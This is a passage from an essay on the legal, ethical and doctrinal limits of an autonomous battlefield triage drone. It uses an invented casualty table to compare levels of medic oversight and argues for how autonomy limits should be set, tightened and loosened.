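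**Law** restricts the drone's uses more than its automation. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, including for wounded enemies, but it doesn't say that a person must work out the order. However, Lee and colleagues warn that medical equipment can lose its legal protection if an army uses it to harm the enemy. A camera that finds wounded soldiers can also find targets, so using one drone for both jobs would bring savings, but the drone could lose its protection.

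**Ethics** gives reasons both for and against using the triage drone. Faster triage saves lives, but an unconscious soldier can't agree to it, and software trained mostly on light-skinned people may miss injuries on darker skin. An enemy could also forge a commander's voice and send the drone away from the wounded. Lee and colleagues would authenticate every order and give the drone priority rules that no order can override.

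Doctrine leaves the decision to medics but limits what they can do. American guidelines tell medics under fire to do little more than stop severe bleeding, so a drone could assess casualties when a medic can't. Culture affects whether anyone uses the result. Medics may ignore a ranking they can't explain, or follow it because they are exhausted. The institutions behind these projects also have different priorities. ATRACT reserves every triage decision for a medic, while the DARPA contest rewarded teams for running their machines autonomously.

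The criteria conflict most over casualties the software labels as beyond help. The table uses invented numbers to compare three arrangements for 100 casualties who need urgent care.

| Arrangement | Treated in time | Not treated in time | Of these, wrongly labelled beyond help and left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medic confirms every ranking before acting | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| The medic follows the ranking at once | 80 | 20 | 5 |
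| The medic follows the ranking but checks anyone labelled beyond help | 78 | 22 | 0 |

Someone who trades the criteria off would let the medic follow the ranking at once, since this saves the most people, unless leaving a casualty on the software's word is more than 1.4 times as bad as another death (15 + (5 × 1.4) = 22). Someone who sets limits might forbid leaving anyone on the software's word alone, and would then choose the third arrangement, even though two more people would die. Staged withdrawal would begin with the medic confirming every ranking, and during that stage eight more people would die than under the third arrangement.

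With numbers like these, the third arrangement is the best choice. The limit has few drawbacks and protects people from a mistake that nobody would otherwise discover. The approval stage should take place in exercises, where the delay kills nobody. Exercises are an imperfect test because the actors have no real injuries, and ATRACT's drone hasn't reached even that stage of testing. An army could automate the search for casualties much sooner, because a casualty the drone misses is no worse off than without it, as long as medics keep looking.

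### Who should choose, and who may change the choice?

Today's limits may not last, and someone will have to decide when each step toward greater autonomy is justified. Lee and colleagues expect later triage drones to be more autonomous, and DARPA's *Surgical* page announces a contest for robots that will first assist trauma surgeons and eventually operate alone.

Legislatures and regulators are best placed to set the limits, because they don't gain from the savings. The people who bear the risk should influence the weights. Townsend and colleagues questioned members of the public, who thought oversight should depend on the risk. One wanted to be able to opt in or out at any time. In *Community perspectives on health AI*, participants wanted patients and their doctors, not an AI tool, to make the decisions.

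An army can't consult wounded soldiers on the battlefield, but it could ask soldiers before they deploy. It can't ask enemy wounded or local civilians, whose interests depend on the law and on medics who apply it impartially. Medical staff should therefore write the triage rules, since a combat commander has a reason to favour soldiers who can soon fight again.

Tightening human control should normally be easier than loosening it. NATO's targeting procedure, which Mark Roorda describes in another chapter of Williams and Scharre's book, already works this way. A commander may impose stricter limits on a unit but needs permission from NATO's political council to attack a kind of target the council hasn't already approved. Similarly, any doctor in a hospital who sees a dangerous pattern could send cases back to human review, while reducing the review would require new evidence and the consent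 of someone outside the department that saves money by reducing it.

Tighter human control can also lead to deaths, as it might have in 2003 if Iraq had launched more missiles after the US Air Force restricted the Patriot missile defense system. An emergency restriction should therefore take effect immediately but expire unless a review confirms it. Permission for a system to work with less human control should also expire, at the latest when an update changes how the software makes decisions.
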